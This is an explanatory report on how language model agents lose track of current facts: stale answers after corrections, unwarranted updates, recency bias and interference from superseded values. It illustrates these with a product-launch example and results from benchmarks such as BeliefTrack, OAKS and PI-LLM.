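# How Language Model Agents Fail to Keep Track of What Is Currently True: Outdated Beliefs, Recency Bias and Difficulty Forgetting

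## How a language model carries information through a long stream

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what text comes next from everything written so far. A language model agent is such a model working on a task with tools, such as a search engine, a calendar or a command line. During a long task, its inputs arrive in sequence, and later ones often change what earlier ones established. For example, a meeting moves, a colleague edits a file, or a customer corrects an order number. To act correctly, the agent has to keep track of which things it has read or concluded are still true. Language models make several characteristic mistakes in doing this. They answer with information that a later message has replaced, abandon conclusions that nothing has called into question, rely too heavily on the latest input, and keep using what a user told them to forget.

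A stream is a sequence of inputs in which later ones may change what earlier ones established. The history is the full ordered record of what has arrived so far, including the model's own outputs. The current state is the set of facts that hold now. A key is a thing worth tracking, such as a launch date, and its value is what the record gives for it, such as 12 May. A superseded value is one that a newer value has replaced, and a stale answer is one that gives a superseded value.

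Suppose an agent is helping a team organise a product launch. The venue requires ten days' notice, so the booking deadline depends on the launch date.

| Step | What happens | Launch date now | Booking deadline now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The manager writes that the launch is on 12 May | 12 May | not yet worked out |
| 2 | The agent concludes that the team must book the venue by 2 May | 12 May | 2 May |
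| 3 | The manager moves the launch to 19 May | 19 May | 9 May |
| 4 | A colleague quotes an old email that says 12 May | 19 May | 9 May |
| 5 | Someone asks the agent for both dates | 19 May | 9 May |

The message in step 3 changes two facts but mentions only one of them. The email in step 4 is the latest text to contain a launch date, but it doesn't change any facts.

### Tokens, the context window and the weights

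Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are mostly longer than a letter and no longer than a word, and gives each one a number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives the example of "cryptocurrency", which splits into "crypt", "ocur" and "rency", while a common word such as "the" stays whole. A model's vocabulary usually holds between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. To generate text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model then selects one token, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Whatever the model writes therefore becomes part of its later input, including its own sentence about 2 May in the launch example.

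The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can use in one call, input and output together. OpenAI's reference page for GPT-6 Astra lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2 at one million. Either window could hold several novels. The five steps of the launch example would take up only a few hundred tokens, so an agent that gets the dates wrong has not run out of space.

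A model also holds information in its weights, the numbers that training sets. This information goes out of date too. GPT-6 Astra's training knowledge ends on 30 April 2026, so without a search tool it has no information about what happened in May. Further training can also make a model lose things it learned earlier. Both problems have their own literatures, but neither occurs in the launch example, because the dates were never in the weights and the weights don't change while the agent works. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, describes the window as a "working memory", separate from the text on which the model trained. This report covers failures involving that working memory and the notes loaded into it.

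### Attention adds entries and erases none

Most current language models are transformers, networks in which information passes from earlier tokens to later ones through an operation called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, defines attention as a weighted sum. For each token the network computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. (These are lists of numbers inside the network. A key in the sense of a tracked thing, such as the launch date, is something else.) The query of the current token, q, meets the key vector k_j of every position j up to and including its own, and each position receives a weight:

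w_j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q · k_m / √d)

In this formula, d is the length of the vectors, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the positions in view. The formula, called the softmax, turns match scores into positive weights that add up to one. For example, scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the weighted average of the value vectors. A transformer repeats this operation in every layer, with several sets of queries, keys and values in parallel.

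The weight on a position depends on how well its key vector matches the query. It reflects whether the text there is still true only to the extent that the network has learned to encode this in the vectors. Modern transformers encode each token's position in its query and key vectors, so a network can learn to prefer later statements, but no built-in rule makes a later value cancel an earlier one. Since an exponential is never zero, every position in view keeps some weight, however small.

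Storage also works by addition. While it generates text, a transformer keeps the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache. The model appends entries to this cache for each new token, as the survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains, and it has no separate operation for rewriting an entry. It computes each token's entries using only that token and the ones before it. The entries for "12 May" in step 1 therefore contain nothing from step 3, and they don't change when step 3 arrives. The correction is stored only in the entries of later tokens. These can encode that the new date replaces the old one, but both dates remain readable, and the answer depends on how the model weighs them when the question comes.

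Other designs can overwrite. In linear attention, a single matrix W of fixed size takes the place of the growing cache. Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, compare several versions of it, among them DeltaNet, which updates its matrix by the delta rule:

W_new = W_old + β (v − W_old k) kᵀ

The product W_old k is what the memory currently returns for the key vector k. The bracket is the difference between that and the new value vector v, and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the network writes the correction. If β is close to 1 and k has length 1, a later lookup with k returns almost exactly v, and the old value vector is gone. The drawback is that the memory has a limited size, so different associations interfere with one another as their number grows. Replacing a fact also takes much more than replacing a vector in one layer. The message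 about 19 May would have to produce nearly the same key vector as the message about 12 May. Cerruti and colleagues compared the designs mainly by training speed and by how well they predict text, in models of 350 million parameters, so their results don't show whether such a model would give fewer stale answers.

### The agent loop and three ways of carrying information forward

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. The surrounding program sends the model a prompt containing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request. The model outputs either a final message or a tool call. If it outputs a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and runs the model again. One user request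 can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

The simplest way to carry information through this loop is to send the whole history again each time, as Codex does. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the server can reuse its earlier computations. Editing earlier text would lose that saving, which gives engineers a financial reason to leave old statements in place. When the working directory changes in the middle of a conversation, Codex appends a new message in the same format as the old one and leaves the old one uncorrected. Only the order of the two messages then shows which directory is current, though that is enough for a careful reader. Outdated values are therefore a normal part of what an agent reads, and would be even if no user ever changed their mind.

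A long enough history outgrows the window, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* notes that answers also get worse as a conversation lengthens. Many agents therefore replace the older part of the history with a summary, a step known as compaction. In Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, the model itself writes the summary, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and dropping redundant tool output. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Agents tend to compact only occasionally because the server has to process the rewritten history afresh, as *ActKV* (2026) notes.

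A good summary of the launch example after step 3 would read "launch 19 May, book venue by 9 May", and the old launch date of 12 May would be absent until the old email reappeared. A bad summary would read "launch 19 May, book venue by 2 May". That is worse than the full history, because it omits the reasoning that tied 2 May to the old launch date, so the mistake looks like an established fact. The venue's ten-day notice period is the kind of detail that Anthropic warns overly aggressive compaction can lose, because its importance shows only later.

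An agent can also keep information in a memory store outside the context window, such as a searchable database or a file of notes, and fetch it when needed. These stores are still useful even though context windows have grown. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a window does not last from one session to the next and offers no way to search months of records selectively or to control who may see them. But the agent then depends on the search. Wrong records distract the model, and if the search misses the right ones, *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) says the agent behaves "as though it never remembered them at all". For example, a search for "launch date" might return the manager's message from step 1 and miss the one from step 3. The model would then answer 12 May even if it correctly read everything in its context window.

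Deployed agents combine these methods. Claude Code loads its standing notes at the start, looks up other files as it works, rereads its recent history, and compacts that history into a summary when the context window fills. An outdated value can remain in any of these places after the agent has corrected or removed it in the others.

### From the history to the current state

The history in the launch example contains 12 May, 2 May and 19 May, but not 9 May, unless the agent has already worked it out. The current state can therefore include a fact that no message stated, and finding it takes more than picking the right line from the record. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Beyond Memory* that an agent's accumulated context mixes evidence about past states with intermediate judgments, and that shortening or reorganising it still produces a record of evidence rather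 than an estimate of the current state.

For the estimate itself they turn to a standard concept from the theory of decisions under incomplete information, the belief state:

b_t(s) = P(s_t = s | h_t)

In this formula s_t is the true state of the world at time t, h_t is the history up to that time, and b_t(s) is the probability that the true state is s, given that history. In the usual mathematical model of such problems, the partially observable Markov decision process, the belief state contains everything in the history that matters for choosing the next action. An agent that kept it perfectly could throw the history away. It could also update the belief step by step. After an action a and a new observation o, the new belief is

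b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum adjusts the old belief to allow for whatever may have changed in the meantime. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely, and ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to one.

The calculation matters when messages are unreliable. Suppose that step 3 had been a remark from a colleague who thought the launch had moved to 19 May. The prior probability of such a move was 5 per cent. The colleague had a 90 per cent chance of making the remark if the launch had moved, and a 10 per cent chance if it had not, because they might have confused it with another event. The probability that the launch has moved is then (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 32 per cent. The agent should become much less sure of 12 May but still treat it as the best answer.

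In the launch example as it stands, none of this arithmetic is necessary, because the manager has the authority to set the date. A simple rule can replace the probabilities when every update is reliable, updates arrive in the order people made them, the value changes in no other way, and the reader can tell an update from a mere mention. The belief state then assigns all the probability to the value in the latest update. The old email in step 4 only mentions a date, so it should have no effect. The rule covers only keys that are updated directly. Nobody announces a new booking deadline, so the agent has to recalculate it by subtracting ten days from the new launch date.

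### What can go wrong in the launch example

Suppose the agent answers 12 May and 2 May in step 5. The 12 May answer is stale, and there are at least two possible explanations. The agent may never have registered the manager's change. This is a failure to update, which means keeping a conclusion after the evidence has changed. Or the agent may have correctly held 19 May until it read the old email, then switched back. This is an unwarranted update, which means changing a conclusion when the evidence gives no reason to. One possible cause is recency bias, or giving too much weight to the latest item. Both explanations lead to the same final answer, so a tester must also ask for the date between steps 3 and 4 to tell them apart.

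An agent that answers 19 May and 2 May has a different problem. It updated the launch date but kept the deadline it had worked out from the old one. The manager's message made that deadline false without mentioning it, a pattern called implicit invalidation, and the agent's own sentence from step 2 is still in the history, stated as fact.

Some wrong answers have little to do with tracking changes. If the agent gives 9 May as the launch date, it has confused two keys. If it gives 10 May as the booking deadline, it may have subtracted incorrectly. A test that counts only right and wrong answers would not distinguish these errors from outdated answers.

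If the manager had moved the launch twenty times, the history would still be short, but it would contain twenty outdated dates for the same key. Loss of accuracy caused by similar, competing entries is called interference, and it is distinct from loss caused by length. If the manager had added in step 3 that the agent should forget the old date, the request would have put a few more tokens at the end of the history, and the agent could still have read 12 May above them.

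## Failing to update and updating without cause

A failure to update and an unwarranted update can produce the same wrong answer, as with 12 May in the launch example, but they need opposite corrections. Making a model quicker to revise its answers tends to reduce failures to update and increase unwarranted updates, so a developer has to know which one is occurring.

### How one accuracy score hides two errors

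A model's score on a test of updating depends partly on how many of the correct answers change. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, receives new information that changes the correct answer to 50 of them, and answers all 100 again. If it got everything right the first time and never changes an answer, it scores 50 per cent in the second round. It also scores 50 per cent if it changes every answer, provided it picks the right new one whenever a change is due. If 80 of the correct answers had changed, never changing an answer would have scored 20 per cent and changing every answer would have scored 80 per cent.

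Real models show the same pattern. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten open-weight (publicly downloadable) models to choose among three candidates with different scores. The rule was to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B had priority, and every model correctly chose B. The researchers then withdrew B's priority and asked again. When another candidate had the highest score, the models were right 93.1 per cent of the time. When B had the highest score, and so was still correct, they were right only 46.7 per cent of the time. Many models had dropped the conclusion along with the original reason for it, although B's score still supported it. The combined accuracy of 69.9 per cent does not show this difference.

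Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 4B had almost the same combined accuracy, about 59 per cent. Qwen3-14B had a strong bias towards changing: it was right in every case that required a change, but in only 17.1 per cent of those that required it to keep B. Gemma 3 4B was mediocre at both, scoring 55.8 per cent when it had to change and 61.7 per cent when it had to keep B.

Dhanda (2026), in *DeltaLogic*, measures the errors separately by counting only the cases in which the model's first answer was correct:

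Inertia = P(second answer = first answer | the correct answer changed, first answer correct)

Over-flip = P(second answer ≠ first answer | the correct answer did not change, first answer correct)

The condition on the first answer excludes cases where the model never solved the problem. On short logic puzzles in which one premise changes, Qwen3-4B had an inertia of 0.60 and an over-flip rate of zero, while Phi-4-mini had 0.20 and 0.10. These figures are rough because each model saw only 20 to 30 puzzles. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "uncertain" every time after the edit, and still scored 40 per cent because "uncertain" was sometimes correct. Its over-flip rate was also zero, which shows that a low rate of one kind of error can come from a model that has stopped giving definite answers.

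Papers use different names for these two errors. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) divides its test into "Belief Update" questions, where new information should change the model's conclusion, and "Belief Maintain" questions, where it should not. One example concludes that a woman will study late in the library because she has an essay to finish. Learning that she will study late if the library stays open casts doubt on this, because the library might close, but learning that she will study late if she has textbooks to read does not. Among about 30 models, those better at updating were often worse at maintaining. For cases where a user presses for an answer, *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) uses "sycophancy" for adopting the user's unsupported answer and "stubbornness" for keeping the original answer when the supplied text contradicts it. *A Benchmark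 and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (2026), which concerns connected robots, uses "premature revision" and "failure to revise".

Logicians have studied this distinction since the 1980s in the AGM theory of belief revision, and *AGM-Bench* tests language models against that theory's rules. One rule, Success, requires a reasoner to accept the new information. Another, Preservation, requires it to keep its existing beliefs if the new information doesn't contradict them. Success would be the wrong rule for the old email in the launch example, because it requires believing whatever arrives last.

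### BeliefTrack: checking the whole belief state

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a set of puzzles in which a model must list every hypothesis that the evidence still allows. The puzzles ask for a full list because a single answer reveals little about which other possibilities the model still considers open. A program computes the correct list after each message, so no human has to judge the answers.

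In Rule Discovery, based on an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, a hidden rule accepts or rejects triples of numbers. With three of the benchmark's candidate rules, an episode could run like this:

| Turn | Message | Rules still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 5, 6): yes | ascending order; sum above 10; positive product |
| 2 | (3, 8, 1): no | ascending order |
| 3 | (2, 6, 9): yes | ascending order |
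| 4 | Correction: the result in turn 2 was yes | sum above 10; positive product |

Turn 3 adds evidence that changes nothing, so the model should keep its list. At turn 4, the model has to restore two rules that it had good reason to exclude earlier. The other task, Circuit Diagnosis, works the same way, but the hypotheses are possible faults in an electrical circuit and the evidence is instrument readings.

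Let S*_t be the correct list after turn t and Ŝ_t the model's list. Xu and colleagues define three failures:

- Failed Stay: the correct list has not changed (S*_t = S*_{t−1}), but the model's list is wrong (Ŝ_t ≠ S*_t).
- Failed Update: the correct list has changed (S*_t ≠ S*_{t−1}), and the model's list is wrong (Ŝ_t ≠ S*_t).
- Failed Isolation: the model's list is right when it sees only the evidence, but wrong when the messages also contain irrelevant remarks. These remarks praise a wrong hypothesis, assert it with authority or urge the model to hurry.

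These definitions resemble over-flip and inertia but don't match them, because they depend on whether the list is right, not on whether the model changed it. A model that gives a wrong list in turn 2 and repeats it in turn 3 commits a Failed Stay without changing anything. A model that revises its list in turn 4 but restores only one of the two rules commits a Failed Update. The rates therefore show which kind of turn a model gets wrong, and only indirectly whether it revises too much or too little.

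The scoring is also strict. Xu and colleagues ran each sample three times and counted it as failed if any run failed. If runs fail independently, a model that fails 20 per cent of single runs will fail 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent, of the samples. The following rates for Qwen3.5-9B, in per cent, use this rule:

| Version of the model | Rule Discovery: Stay | Update | Isolation | Circuit Diagnosis: Stay | Update | Isolation |
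|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 47.0 | 60.0 | 83.7 | 43.2 | 62.7 | 95.4 |
| With detailed instructions | 49.0 | 69.0 | 81.4 | 47.4 | 63.5 | 81.4 |
| Trained on Rule Discovery | 6.0 | 8.0 | 18.6 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 34.9 |
| Trained on Circuit Diagnosis | 31.0 | 34.0 | 41.9 | 12.1 | 15.9 | 16.3 |

If runs are independent, the unmodified model's Failed Stay rate of 47 per cent in Rule Discovery corresponds to failure in about 19 per cent of single runs. The older Qwen2.5-7B failed 97 to 99 per cent of samples on all six measures. On the same assumption, 99 per cent corresponds to about 78 per cent of single runs, so its results are poor even after allowing for the scoring rule. The isolation figures for Qwen3.5-9B come from only 43 samples per task, so a few samples more or less would change them noticeably.

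Larger models did better but still made many mistakes. In a pilot test on 135 Rule Discovery examples with irrelevant remarks, the error rate was 46.7 per cent for Qwen3.5-Plus, 31.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 20.0 per cent for GPT-5.2.

Unmodified models lost the correct list more often when more redundant evidence followed after it had settled. They also failed to apply corrections more often the later those corrections arrived. Among the irrelevant remarks, confident assertions hurt performance the most.

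Instructions hardly helped. The researchers told the models to keep a set of valid evidence, recheck every hypothesis each turn, ignore opinions, and restore hypotheses when a correction removed the evidence against them. These instructions describe almost all of the correct procedure, yet four of Qwen3.5-9B's six failure rates rose. Qwen2.5-7B improved on every measure, most of all on Failed Stay in Circuit Diagnosis, which fell from 99 to 48 per cent, but its other five rates remained between 79 and 95 per cent. Park and colleagues also found small gains across five models and four tasks. Asking the models to reconsider the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points where the answer should have stayed the same, compared with 1.4 points for a general request to be accurate.

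### Training a model on the belief state

Training had a much larger effect. Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each and becomes more likely to produce answers like the better ones. For each prompt the model wrote eight answers, and the training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The reward was the Jaccard index, which measures how far two sets overlap:

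R = |Ŝ_t ∩ S*_t| / |Ŝ_t ∪ S*_t|

In turn 4 of the example, the correct list is "sum above 10" and "positive product". Listing only "sum above 10" earns 1/2. Listing "ascending order" and "sum above 10" earns 1/3, because the two lists share one of three distinct rules. A reward for exact matches would be zero in both cases, so the model could not learn that one answer was closer.

Training on Rule Discovery lowered Qwen3.5-9B's average failure rate across the six measures from 65.3 per cent to 18.1 per cent with the Jaccard reward, which gives partial credit, but only to 31.1 per cent with an exact-match reward. The training data mixed turns that called for a new list with turns that called for the old one, so a model could not score well by always revising or never revising.

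The training and test puzzles used different hidden rules and faults, so simple memorisation cannot explain the gains. Failed Isolation fell sharply even though none of the training examples contained irrelevant remarks. Training on one task also improved performance on the other, though less than training on that other task did. Scores on general tests of mathematics and knowledge stayed about the same.

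Park and colleagues found much weaker transfer when they fine-tuned five models on correct answers. Accuracy in cases where the answer should stay the same rose by 31.5 to 53.2 points on the task used for training, but training on the candidate task raised it by only 2.0 to 6.0 points on the other three tasks. The experiments differ in method and in how far the models had to generalise. In both BeliefTrack tasks, the model lists the hypotheses consistent with the evidence, using the same output format. Moving from candidate scores to formal logic is a bigger step. The BeliefTrack results are good evidence that a model can learn to maintain such a list, but weaker evidence that it would then keep track of a product launch.

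To find where the untrained models went wrong, Xu and colleagues also stopped the conversation at successive turns and asked the model to rank all the hypotheses. Correct hypotheses drifted down the ranking even when the evidence stayed the same, and often remained low after a correction that should have restored them. In other cases the model ranked a correct hypothesis first but still left it out of its list, so some failures occur after the model has found the answer but before it writes it down. This evidence is indirect, because the ranking is itself a response to a prompt and may differ from what the model computes when it isn't asked to rank.

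In a more direct test, the researchers altered the network's hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer computes for a token. They took cases in which the untrained model was wrong and the trained one right, and averaged the difference between their hidden states to get a vector v. They then added a multiple of v to the untrained model's hidden state h just before it answered, giving h + αv. In Rule Discovery this cut Failed Stay by 78.6 per cent, Failed Update by 92.3 per cent and Failed Isolation by 48.8 per cent, but they had chosen the layer and the strength α on the same cases, which inflates the result. In Circuit Diagnosis, where they kept those settings fixed, the reductions were 20.7, 23.5 and 12.8 per cent. A modest part of what training changes is therefore a shift that works in both tasks.

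### OAKS: asking the same question after every chunk

BeliefTrack episodes are short and state their evidence plainly. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests models on longer streams using OAKS (Online Adaptation to Continual Knowledge Streams). The model reads a text in chunks of about 2,000 tokens and, after each chunk, answers the same questions using everything it has read so far. Each question has a reference answer for every point in the text. The correct answer to a typical question changes 4.7 times.

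The OAKS-BABI dataset intersperses 128,000 tokens of unrelated fiction with simple sentences about people moving around and picking up objects. Its 1,224 questions include "Where is Daniel?" and "How many times has Sandra moved?" OAKS-Novel uses 39 complete novels and 870 multiple-choice questions, such as which means of transport Phileas Fogg is currently using in *Around the World in Eighty Days*. Freelancers who already knew the books checked the answers chunk by chunk.

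Kim and colleagues tested 14 models in March 2026. The table shows the models' percentage accuracy when they read the accumulated text directly, with questions grouped by how often the correct answer changes. In the highest group, the answer changes at least six times in OAKS-BABI and at least five times in OAKS-Novel.

| Dataset and model | All questions | Few changes | Moderate | Many changes |
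|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAKS-BABI, average | 39.4 | 42.2 | 40.6 | 33.3 |
| OAKS-BABI, Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3 | 70.3 | 69.3 | 55.6 |
| OAKS-Novel, average | 57.5 | 65.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| OAKS-Novel, Gemini 3 Pro | 75.5 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 73.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro had the best result on OAKS-BABI, but the older Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly ahead on the novels, at 76.7 per cent. The Gemini models reasoned before answering and most of the others did not, so part of their lead comes from the extra reasoning. The two datasets also aren't directly comparable, because on the novels a model can pick from a list of options and may know the plot from its training.

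Accuracy fell as changes became more frequent, plausibly because of the interference caused by repeatedly overwriting one key. It also fell as the stream went on, especially in OAKS-BABI, where the text usually states a fact only once. A model that misses the fact then has no later chance to learn it, whereas novels tend to return to important developments.

### Eight behaviours at each step

Since the questions stay the same, Kim and colleagues could compare each answer with the one before it. They checked whether the correct answer had changed since the last chunk, whether the model's answer had changed, and whether its current answer was right, which gives eight combinations. The percentages are averages on OAKS-BABI for four models, two of them tested both with and without reasoning.

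| Correct answer | Model's answer | If the model is now right | If the model is now wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | Adaptability, 38.1% | Maladaptation, 29.7% |
| Changes | Stays | Prescience, 11.2% | Stubbornness, 21.1% |
| Stays | Changes | Lag, 11.1% | Volatility, 32.1% |
| Stays | Stays | Stability, 30.7% | Obstinacy, 26.1% |

Some of these names can mislead. Prescience means that the model was already giving an answer before it became correct, which may be luck. Volatility includes switches from one wrong answer to another, so the model has not always abandoned a correct answer.

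The percentages in the two upper rows add up to 100, as do those in the two lower rows, but the two pairs cover very different numbers of intervals, because no change is due in 94 per cent of them. Volatility therefore accounts for about 30 per cent of all intervals and Stubbornness for little more than 1 per cent. Failures to update still matter, because a single one can cause errors for as long as the new value remains current. If a model misses a change and repeats the old answer for ten more chunks, it adds one case of Stubbornness and ten of Obstinacy.

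### Latency, distraction and missed phases

To show how long errors last, Kim and colleagues divide each stream into phases, during which the correct answer stays the same, and sort every wrong answer into one of three groups. Acquisition latency covers wrong answers before the first correct one in a phase, and distraction susceptibility covers those after it. If the model is never right during a phase, all of that phase's intervals count as phase miss. Each count is divided by the total number of intervals.

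Suppose the correct answer is A for four intervals and then B for six:

| Interval | Correct answer | Model's answer | Behaviour | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | – | – |
| 2 | A | A | Stability | – |
| 3 | A | C | Volatility | Distraction |
| 4 | A | A | Lag | – |
| 5 | B | A | Stubbornness | Latency |
| 6 | B | A | Obstinacy | Latency |
| 7 | B | B | Lag | – |
| 8 | B | B | Stability | – |
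| 9 | B | A | Volatility | Distraction |
| 10 | B | B | Lag | – |

Accuracy is 6/10, latency 2/10 and distraction 2/10. Phase miss is zero, because the model was right at least once in each phase. The four numbers always add up to one, so the three error measures together account for all of the lost accuracy.

If the model had answered A in all of intervals 5 to 10, accuracy would have been 3/10, phase miss 6/10 and distraction 1/10. When a model gives even one correct answer in a phase, none of the errors in that phase count as phase misses. This favours models that change their answers often, since they are more likely to give the right one by chance, particularly on questions with few plausible answers.

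### Models that over-update and models that under-update

On OAKS-BABI, models with nearly the same accuracy went wrong in different ways. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Phase miss | Distraction | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.8 | 30.3 | 26.5 | 5.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 37.5 | 15.1 | 38.8 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 35.8 | 23.2 | 34.0 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 43.6 | 10.4 | 37.0 | 9.0 |
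| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.2 | 22.3 | 28.3 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 56.2 | 7.0 | 31.8 | 5.1 |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, often updated without cause. It changed its answer in 59 per cent of the intervals in which the correct answer stayed the same, compared with 39 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. In most phases it gave the correct answer at some point, but then often switched to a wrong one. Phases in which the model never found the correct answer made up twice as large a share of Gemma's intervals as of GPT-OSS-120B's. An agent built on GPT-OSS-120B would benefit from a check before it abandons an answer, while one built on Gemma would need help noticing when the correct answer changes.

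Reasoning before answering mainly reduced missed phases, whose share fell from 23.2 to 10.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B and from 22.3 to 7.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Accuracy rose most on questions that combine several tracked facts, such as where one person was when another last entered the kitchen.

Distraction went up slightly in both models, partly because a phase that the model misses completely can't add to distraction. A fairer measure is the share of answers that are wrong, counting from the first correct answer in a phase, which is distraction divided by the sum of accuracy and distraction. This share fell from about 40 to 36 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from about 49 to 46 per cent for Qwen3-30B. Reasoning therefore made the models much better at finding the current answer but only a little better at keeping it. On the novels, accuracy fell with reasoning, from 62.8 to 61.8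 per cent for Qwen3-30B and from 67.3 to 65.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Whether a model changes its answers too readily or too rarely also depends on the material. Without reasoning, Qwen3-30B leaned towards needless changes on OAKS-BABI, with 36.7 per cent Volatility against 28.1 per cent Obstinacy. On the novels it mostly erred by repeating wrong answers, with 10.5 per cent Volatility and 26.2 per cent Obstinacy. Park and colleagues saw a similar reversal in Qwen3-4B. After a withdrawal in the candidate task, it was right in all cases that required a change and in 29.2 per cent of those that did not. On ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, the figures were 15.4 and 49.0 per cent. A developer therefore cannot measure a model's tendency on one task and apply the same correction to every other task.

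Experiments with probabilities instead of single answers show the same disagreement, but their errors are a matter of degree. In the earlier example of an unreliable colleague, the probability that the launch has moved should rise from 5 to about 32 per cent. A model that goes to 80 per cent has over-updated, and one that stops at 10 per cent has under-updated, though both moved in the right direction. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that all the models tested overreacted to new data when choosing experiments. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), by contrast, Llama 3.1 70B's updates were about the right size early in repeated games and too small later. A long history of play may weaken the effect of each new observation, but the tasks and models in the two studies differ too much to establish the cause.

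How strongly a model updates can also depend on whether the new evidence is good or bad news. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) used intensive-care records and held the earlier assessment fixed. Models reacted more strongly to signs that a patient's breathing was worsening than to matched signs of improvement. Prompting didn't restore reliable updating there either.

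### Memory systems on a changing stream

Giving a model less to read might prevent some distraction. Kim and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on OAKS-BABI, using Qwen2.5-7B throughout so that only the method of carrying information forward differed.

| Method | Accuracy, all questions (%) | Many changes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full text, as far as it fits | 24.7 | 22.4 |
| The 30 most recent chunks | 27.6 | 25.5 |
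| Search for the 30 most relevant chunks | 32.4 | 27.5 |
| HippoRAG2, search over a graph of linked facts | 20.8 | 18.5 |
| A-Mem, a network of linked notes | 30.3 | 25.6 |
| MemAgent, a memory rewritten after each chunk | 31.3 | 29.1 |

Simple search did best overall, but MemAgent did best when answers changed often. This fits MemAgent's design, since rewriting the memory lets the model replace an old value, whereas search may return old and new values together. But the margin is small, and all these scores are low.

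The effect of search also varied between models. On OAKS-BABI, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B from 35.8 to 37.8 per cent and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 60.3 to 62.2 per cent, but lowered that of Gemini 3 Pro from 66.3 to 51.3 per cent. The ranking for Qwen2.5-7B may therefore not hold for other models. Kim and colleagues attribute MemAgent's limited success partly to its training, which rewarded only the answer after the final chunk. Such a reward gives the model no direct signal about whether its memory was correct before that point.

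## Interference from superseded values

Interference may explain why models did worse on OAKS questions whose answers changed often. But such questions can also be harder for other reasons, so OAKS can't show how much of the loss comes from interference. Researchers have measured interference more directly with artificial streams, in which they control the number of superseded values.

In psychology, proactive interference occurs when older material disturbs the recall of newer material, as when someone who has moved house gives their previous postcode. Retroactive interference occurs when newer material disturbs the recall of older material, as when the same person, after some years at the new address, can no longer remember the old postcode. If the manager in the launch example moved the launch twenty times, proactive interference would make the current date harder to recall, and retroactive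 interference would make the original date harder to recall.

Both kinds of interference affect people. In a typical experiment, volunteers learn to pair a cue with one word and later with another. According to a summary in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026), the newer pairing usually disrupts recall of the older one more than the reverse, although long practice on the older pairing can change that. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) cites evidence that proactive interference in people levels off. After a certain number of earlier pairings, further ones hardly affect recall of the latest, apparently because people stop associating the cue with outdated words as they learn new ones.

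### PI-LLM: up to 400 values per key

Wang and Sun built a test called PI-LLM, in which a model reads a stream of short entries that each give a key a value, then must report the last value of every key. With only two keys, a stream could be "visual art: mosaic; tools: hammer; visual art: fresco; tools: chisel; visual art: etching; tools: pliers", and the correct answer would be etching and pliers. The real test has 46 keys, and each receives between 3 and 400 values, all words from the key's category. Entries for different keys are mixed in random order.

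The tests ended in May 2025 and covered models with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of n, the number of values per key:

accuracy ≈ a − b log₂ n

Here a and b are constants for each model, and b is the accuracy lost each time n doubles. Going from 5 to 10 values therefore lowers accuracy about as much as going from 100 to 200. Medium-sized models started with perfect scores, and all but one fell to zero by 400 values. The largest models were still fairly accurate at that point.

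The types of errors also changed as the number of superseded values grew. When there were few, most wrong answers were values from just before the current one. As the number increased, the wrong answers came from further back in the stream. When it was highest, models increasingly gave values that had never appeared, and many of their other errors were among the key's first few values.

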